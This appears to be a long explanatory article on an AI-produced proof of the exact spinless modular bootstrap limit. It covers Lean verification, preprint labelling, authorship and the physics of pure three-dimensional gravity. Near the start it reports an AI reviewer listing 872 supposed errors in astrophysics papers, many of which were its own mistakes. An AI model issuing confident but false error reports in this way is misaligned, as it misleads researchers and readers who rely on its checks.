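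A second derivation is most useful when the person or model doing it starts from the definitions, without seeing the first proof. Another copy of the same model may repeat the same misunderstanding. An AI reviewer can also report faults that don't exist. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes a widely shared analysis for which Claude Opus 5.5 listed 872 major errors in published papers. Specialists quickly saw that many of the errors were the AI's own. The first item concerned a paper that reported agreement between simulated and observed galaxies. Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, found the paper's wording perhaps generous but supported by evidence. The model's correction relied heavily on one calibration that astronomers generally avoid.

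### Machine-checked proof

The most reliable way to check a proof's logic is to write it in a formal language such as Lean, so that a computer can verify each step. In September 2026 Claude did this for Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including proofs of 29,500 intermediate theorems. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the volunteer communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

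No Lean version of the bootstrap proof appears to be public. Such a version would rule out missed cases and sign errors, including at the very high dimensions that numerical tests cannot reach. It would not show that the theorem is about the right problem. For example, if the definition of the vacuum's family lacked the factor (1 − q)², Lean would accept a correct proof about the wrong linear program. Someone who knows the subject would still have to read the definitions and the final statement, which are much shorter than the proof.

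A specialist would also look for problems other than logical errors. For example, the statement might cover only large central charges or use the larger U(1)^c symmetry, or a key step might already exist in the sphere packing literature under another name. Specialists are slower than computers and can miss a gap in a long argument, so their reading complements a formal check but does not replace it.

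### Hexagon and authorship

Anthropic's post links to two preprints on Hexagon, one for each problem. They have consecutive numbers, so they probably reached the repository at about the same time. Hexagon does not peer-review submissions. It screens each one automatically, and during its beta phase a human moderator also looks at each one before it appears. Hexagon states that acceptance is "not a judgment of correctness, quality, or novelty".

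Hexagon does give each entry two labels that a traditional preprint lacks. One shows whether people or AI wrote most of the text, and the other shows whether humans understand all parts of the work, some parts or none. In the *Quantum Physics* listing, for example, Teo Banica contributed a 42-page paper on a class of matrices, labelled as mainly AI-generated, with some parts understood by humans. Antti Hippeläinen contributed a 37-page paper on entropy in holographic theories, also labelled as mainly AI-generated, but with no parts understood by humans.

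People can still check the paper that carries that last label. Some of its results show that a certain kind of proof does not exist, and these rely on files that let a simple program confirm that a search covered every possibility. Other results rest on exact formulas or on 126 explicit examples. Only the results about inequalities of arbitrary size depend on written proofs. Similarly, the label on the bootstrap preprint describes how well people understand the proof, not whether it is correct.

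The entries on Hexagon name a contributor, but that doesn't settle who should count as the author when AI did most of the work. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, published an article on authorship on 24 November. Authorship matters for more than credit because readers usually turn to an author when they find a gap or need an explanation. A model can answer questions about its proof, but only a person or an organisation can take responsibility for correcting the published version.

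### Reactions and later work

Little has been published about the bootstrap proof, and as of early December 2026 no specialist in the bootstrap or sphere packing appears to have published a signed assessment of it. Early comment came from people who follow AI. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about new models, quoted Anthropic's claim about the two black hole problems on the day the company released Fable 5.2, about a week before the technical post appeared.

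*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test of AI models devised by Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague. They collected research problems that other physicists had solved but never published, each of which would take a leading expert about a day. In September the best models solved about 60 per cent, according to preliminary results. By the time the full set was ready, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90 per cent. Marking the test is straightforward because the solutions are already known, whereas an answer to an open problem such as the bootstrap limit has to be checked without a known solution.

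Named commentators responded to two other AI results in theoretical physics, neither of which concerns the bootstrap. On 26 November Oppenheim criticised a paper from the day before, in which a Stanford physicist credited GPT-6 Astra with help on a proposed quantum theory of gravity. He wrote that the paper did not come close to establishing such a theory. Two months earlier, the former physicist Matt von Hippel had described how Claude met a challenge he had set to AI companies, a very long calculation in particle theory. His account, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), appeared as a guest post on Anthropic's website.

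Research on closely related questions continued in November, including the paper on theories just above c = 1 and *CFTs with Large Virasoro Primary Gaps* (2026). *CFTs with Large Virasoro Primary Gaps* studies actual theories with large gaps, which any upper bound has to allow. It cites Hellerman's inequality, *Modular Bootstrap Revisited* and earlier work that obtained large gaps from the Barnes-Wall lattices, a family of highly symmetric lattices. Neither paper appears to respond to Claude's proof. Less than three weeks passed between Anthropic's post and early December, a short time for specialists to check a new proof and write a paper that builds on it.

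## What the exact limit means for quantum gravity

Anthropic describes the modular bootstrap as a technique for testing candidate theories of quantum gravity. The test can reject a candidate, but it cannot show that one exists. The exact limit of the spinless version is the largest gap that a list of dimensions and weights can have and still pass the test. No actual CFT need have a gap that large, and the limit does not settle whether pure gravity exists.

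The exact limit is only an upper bound on the gap in actual CFTs. If the limit were 130 at c = 1,200, the largest gap in any actual CFT could still be 110 or 60.

The exact limit doesn't resolve whether pure gravity exists, whatever its value. Pure gravity has a gap near c/12, and Friedan and Keller showed in 2013 that no spinless functional can exclude a gap of (c − 1)/12. The method could therefore never have ruled out pure gravity or shown that a theory must contain particles lighter than black holes. If Claude's result concerns theories with only Virasoro symmetry, as seems likely, it ends the search for better spinless functionals, and a tighter bound would require an additional condition.

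### Between the threshold and the limit

Two months before Anthropic's announcement, it was already possible to show that, at large c, the exact limit exceeds the black hole threshold, about c/12, by an amount that grows in proportion to c. *Large gaps and BTZ entropy in modular spectra with positive integer degeneracies* (Chang, Liu and Ma, 2026) constructs spectra with a gap of (1 + κ)(c − 1)/12, for any sufficiently small fixed κ > 0 and every sufficiently large c. These spectra meet all the conditions of the spinless problem and several more, so the exact limit must be at least as large as their gap.

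This is the closest overlap with Claude's result but does not determine the exact value. Chang and colleagues did not look for the largest possible κ. The proven bound of c/8.503 keeps κ below about 0.41, and the numerical estimate of c/9.08 would keep it below about 0.32.

A spectrum whose gap is between the threshold and the limit lacks the lightest black holes as well as any particles lighter than black holes. At c = 1,200 the threshold is 100, and the BTZ entropy formula predicts about 10^299 states near Δ = 130. If the exact limit is close to the extrapolated 132, a spectrum without any of these states can pass the test.

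A spectrum with missing states can pass the modular bootstrap test because those states would barely affect the partition function. At the self-dual temperature, a state of energy E has weight e^(−2πE), so 10^299 states with energy 30 would contribute about e^500. The vacuum contributes e^628, about 10^56 times as much. Small changes among the heavier states can compensate for the missing contribution.

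*Parity and the modular bootstrap* (2018) interprets the leading term of Hellerman's bound, c/6, as the dimension of the lightest BTZ black hole that dominates the partition function at some temperature. Black holes with dimensions between c/12 and c/6 exist, but at every temperature either thermal radiation in empty space or a heavier black hole contributes more to the partition function. The exact limit falls in this range.

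For years, many physicists expected the largest gap in actual CFTs to approach c/12, because every theory of three-dimensional gravity has black holes from that point upwards. In *The Spectral Edge at Large Central Charge and Black Hole Statistics*, Eric Perlmutter questions this reasoning because some CFTs may have so much special structure that ordinary gravity does not describe them.

In free-field theories based on Narain lattices, the typical gap, counting primaries of the larger U(1)^c symmetry, is about c/17.08 at large c, and a calculation resembling gravity gives the same value. The best proven upper bound is c/9.797. At c = 1,200, the typical gap is about 70 and the bound is about 122, so gravity may describe a typical theory but provide little information about the one with the largest gap. By the same logic, a CFT with only Virasoro symmetry and a gap above c/12 would be unusual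 but would not contradict what is known about gravity.

### Adding spin

The most obvious condition to add is full modular invariance, which uses slanted tori to keep track of spin. It improves the bounds at small and moderate c but has not yet produced a better general bound at large c, partly because the calculation is much larger. A slanted torus has two parameters, so a functional with derivatives up to order 43 can use more than 500 odd-order derivatives instead of 22. The functional must also have the right sign for each spin separately.

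Spin also allows a sharper definition of pure gravity. The *twist* of a primary is Δ − |J|, where J is its spin. A BTZ black hole must satisfy Mℓ ≥ |J|, so its twist is at least c/12, or (c − 1)/12 after the leading quantum correction. In pure gravity every new primary should have at least this twist, including those with very large spin.

In 2019 Nathan Benjamin, Hirosi Ooguri, Shu-Heng Shao and Yifan Wang argued that this is impossible. On a slanted torus, left-moving and right-moving waves can have different temperatures. Making one temperature very low and the other very high isolates states with low twist and large spin. Modular invariance then gives their density in terms of the vacuum, much as Cardy's formula does for heavy states.

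The largest term in this density vanishes at the twist threshold. The next term is positive there for even spin and negative for odd spin, so the total density at large odd spin is negative in an exponentially narrow range just above the threshold. A negative number of states is impossible, so something other than the vacuum must contribute.

A light primary could supply the missing positive contribution. If its twist is 2h, its contribution at spin J grows roughly as

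exp[4π√(((c − 1)/24 − h)J)].

The vacuum's main term has h = 0, and the exponent of the negative term is half as large. The light primary can keep up with the negative term only if

√((c − 1)/24 − h) ≥ ½√((c − 1)/24),

which means h ≤ (c − 1)/32. Its twist is then at most (c − 1)/16. At c = 1,201, the black hole threshold is 100 and this limit is 75, so the theory would need an object clearly lighter than a black hole.

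The weak point is the assumption that a light primary must fill the narrow range. Chang and colleagues constructed spectra in which infinitely many heavier primaries fill it together. Every new primary in these spectra has a twist of at least (c − 1)/12, and no multiplicity is negative. The 2019 limit on the twist therefore cannot follow from the torus partition function alone. It might still hold for complete CFTs, which must satisfy further conditions.

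### Requiring whole numbers

The requirement that multiplicities be whole numbers is hard to use because it is not linear. *Improving Modular Bootstrap Bounds with Integrality* (2023) presents a method for including it, which slightly lowered the bound near c = 1 and eliminated all but a discrete set of points on the boundary of an earlier bound.

*Constraining the spectral gap of 2d CFTs just above c=1* obtained its strongest results by counting primaries of spin 1. For an assumed gap, functionals give both a lower and an upper limit on the number of these primaries with dimensions between 1 and 1 + w. At the best w, both limits lie strictly between three and four pairs, each made up of a primary and its mirror image. The number of pairs must be whole, so the assumed gap is impossible.

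Spin 1 probably works best because a theory with c barely above 1 resembles a free field on a circle of some radius r. The free field has two spin-1 primaries at dimension 1 and four more at (r² + 1/r²)/2. When r is large, this leaves a wide range of dimensions between the two groups with no spin-1 primaries. The lightest spinless primary above the vacuum has dimension equal to half the smaller of r² and 1/r², so its dimension is never more than 1/2.

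A different approach is to search for spectra directly. Benjamin, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) did this in *Descending into the Modular Bootstrap* for central charges between 1 and 8/7, where no CFT is known. They chose trial spectra with whole-number multiplicities, cut them off at a maximum dimension, and used machine-learning methods to reduce the violation of modular invariance. To judge whether the remaining violation was acceptable, they estimated how much of it came from the cut-off. They say the strategy behind this estimate came out of discussions with Claude Opus 4.1, an earlier Anthropic model.

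The search produced candidate spectra that violate modular invariance no more than a known CFT would with the same cut-off. These candidates seem to belong to continuous families. But for c between 1 and 1.06, the search found no good candidates with gaps between 0.3 and 0.5, even though the bound with spin, c/6 + 1/3, allows gaps slightly above 0.5. The spinless bound there is just over 0.6, so the gaps of actual theories may be well below it.

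The search cannot prove that nothing exists in the empty region, and some of its candidates might disappear with a higher cut-off. Benjamin and colleagues found signs that raising the cut-off shrinks the set of candidates.

At large c, the whole-number condition constrains the spectrum much less, because rounding hardly matters. Chang and colleagues made this precise with spectra that have whole-number spins, positive whole-number multiplicities and full modular invariance, but whose gap still has a slope above 1/12. Taking spin and whole numbers into account may lower the spinless limit, but it cannot lower the limit's slope to 1/12, the slope of the black hole threshold.

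### Adding the statistics of black holes

Perlmutter adds a different kind of condition, based on how physicists expect the energy levels of black holes to behave. They expect the levels to be irregular in the same way as the eigenvalues of a large random matrix. Neighbouring eigenvalues repel each other, so the number in a given range stays close to its average. The condition excludes theories with special arithmetic structure, which may be the ones with the largest gaps.

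The method compares two possible partition functions with the same primaries up to Δ = (c − 1)/12. Subtracting one from the other removes the vacuum and leaves only heavy states. For each spinless primary, let λ be Δ − (c − 1)/12, and let a_λ be the difference between its multiplicities in the two spectra. Perlmutter combines these numbers into an *L-function*, a relative of the Riemann zeta function:

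L(s) = ζ(2s) Σ a_λ / λ^(s − 1/2).

Modular invariance means that this function, multiplied by known factors, stays the same when s is replaced with 1 − s. Like the zeta function, it can also be written as a product over its zeros. Comparing the sum with the product gives an equation for log λ₁, where λ₁ belongs to the lightest spinless primary on which the spectra differ. If λ₁ grew in proportion to c, log λ₁ would grow without limit, and the other terms in the equation would have to match it. An exact match is unlikely in a spectrum without special structure.

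Perlmutter proves this under two assumptions. The fluctuations in the number of heavy states must grow no faster than fixed powers of c and λ, and the light and heavy parts of the sum must not nearly cancel. The gap can then exceed (c − 1)/12 only by an amount that becomes negligible compared with c, so its slope is at most 1/12. The method compares pairs of spectra, so it limits only the smaller of the two gaps, and one exceptional value at each large c could exceed the bound.

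This is much stronger than any spinless bound, but nobody has shown that a particular CFT with a large central charge meets the assumptions. At a given large c, the spectra with κ > 0 have a continuous range of gaps above the threshold. Perlmutter's theorem permits only one exception, so nearly all of these spectra must break at least one of its assumptions.

### The case for and against pure gravity

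In 2007 Alexander Maloney and Witten tried to calculate the partition function of pure gravity directly, rather than start from consistency conditions as the modular bootstrap does. This means adding up the contributions of all spacetimes whose boundary is a given torus. The known solutions are solid doughnuts that differ in which cycle of the torus shrinks to a point inside. The spacetime is a Euclidean black hole if the time circle shrinks, and empty anti-de Sitter space with thermal radiation if the space circle does. In infinitely many other solutions, the cycle that shrinks is a combination of the two.

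The regularised sum is modular invariant and has a single vacuum. But above the vacuum its spectrum is continuous, and at Δ = (c − 1)/12 it contains minus six spinless primaries. Maloney and Witten concluded that if pure gravity exists, the known solutions cannot be the only contributions. Benjamin, Ooguri, Shao and Wang later found that the density is also negative in narrow ranges at large odd spin.

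Several proposals remove the negative densities, but each has a drawback. Benjamin, Scott Collier and Maloney added conical defects, which are particles lighter than black holes, so the result is no longer pure gravity. Henry Maxfield and Gustavo Turiaci included geometries that do not solve Einstein's equations. This made the density near the threshold positive and moved its edge slightly, but the spectrum remained continuous. Gabriele Di Ubaldo and Perlmutter proposed a completion inspired by string theory, with a positive spectrum and a gap of exactly (c − 1)/12. That spectrum also has a continuous part, and some of its states have a left-moving or right-moving dimension below the black hole threshold.

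Chang and colleagues repaired the Maloney-Witten function without these drawbacks, though they did not derive the correction from gravity. They worked upwards in energy and replaced the continuous density in each small interval with a finite number of levels. The new levels have whole-number multiplicities and match the original density in total weight and in many of its averages. Each replacement comes with a correction that preserves modular invariance and affects only energies above the finished levels. The matched averages keep these corrections small enough for the infinite process to converge. The two main theorems, on the gaps and on black hole entropy, have complete proofs in Lean.

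Besides the spectra with κ > 0, the construction produces spectra with a gap of (c − 1)/12 + δ for any fixed δ ≥ 0. These come closest to what pure gravity requires. Their number of states, smoothed over a small range of energies, agrees with the BTZ prediction to every order in 1/c. This agreement includes the light black holes between c/12 and c/6, whose number thermodynamics alone does not determine. The spectra with κ > 0 instead lack the lightest black holes and have an exponential excess of states just above the gap.

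These results remove one argument against pure gravity, because they show that its torus partition function can be consistent. They do not show that the theory exists. Many different spectra at the same c have the required properties, and the construction does not select one of them or provide the correlation functions that a CFT needs.

Tierz (2025), in *Finite Gauss–Sum Modular Kernels*, reaches the opposite conclusion. The paper claims to prove that pure gravity cannot exist for any c > 1, assuming the theory is a unitary CFT with a discrete spectrum, no conserved currents beyond the stress tensor, and no new primary below (c − 1)/12. The argument uses a hexagonal torus, on which odd-spin and even-spin primaries contribute with opposite signs. An earlier inequality by Ferdinando Gliozzi limited the lightest odd-spin primary to at most 0.092 above that threshold. Tierz calculates a further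 term that is supposed to lower this limit by at least 0.103, which would put an odd-spin primary below the threshold.

This conflicts with the spectra of Chang and colleagues. Tierz writes that no discrete spectrum can cancel the extra term. The argument uses only the torus partition function, so it should exclude their spectra too, but a machine-checked proof shows that those spectra exist.

Another result in the same paper looks doubtful. It limits the dimension of the lightest spinless primary to (c − 1)/12 + 0.228, which is 0.478 at c = 4. The theory of eight free fermions has c = 4 and appears to break this limit, because it has no spinless primary between the vacuum and Δ = 1. Tierz states the result for a "spinless" CFT, which might exclude the fermion theory. But if "spinless" means that all primaries have spin 0, no such CFT exists, because Cardy's formula requires primaries with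 spin. The no-go theorem is therefore weak evidence against pure gravity.

Another possibility is that pure gravity corresponds to an average over many CFTs. For Narain theories, such an average has a three-dimensional description involving Chern-Simons theory, a gauge theory. Averaging would explain a continuous spectrum, because the discrete levels of many theories would merge into a continuum. But an average of non-negative densities cannot be negative, so averaging would not explain the negative densities in the Maloney-Witten sum, which would still need a correction.

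The more serious difficulty for pure gravity as a single theory is the lack of examples. Benjamin and colleagues point out that no fully explicit CFT is known with a discrete spectrum, infinitely many primaries and no conserved currents beyond the stress tensor, whatever its gap. One lattice model is conjectured to lead to such a theory, with c of about 2.1. Pure gravity would need a theory of this kind at large c, with a gap close to the largest that black holes permit.

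To turn one of their spectra into a theory, Chang and colleagues suggest testing whether it allows consistent correlation functions on the sphere and torus, and then a consistent partition function on a surface with two holes. *The Virasoro Bootstrap* (2026) applies the sphere condition near central charge c = 1 and finds signs that, as c grows, its bounds approach those from a much smaller part of the conformal symmetry. The full Virasoro symmetry may therefore add little to the sphere test at the large values of c where spacetime becomes classical.
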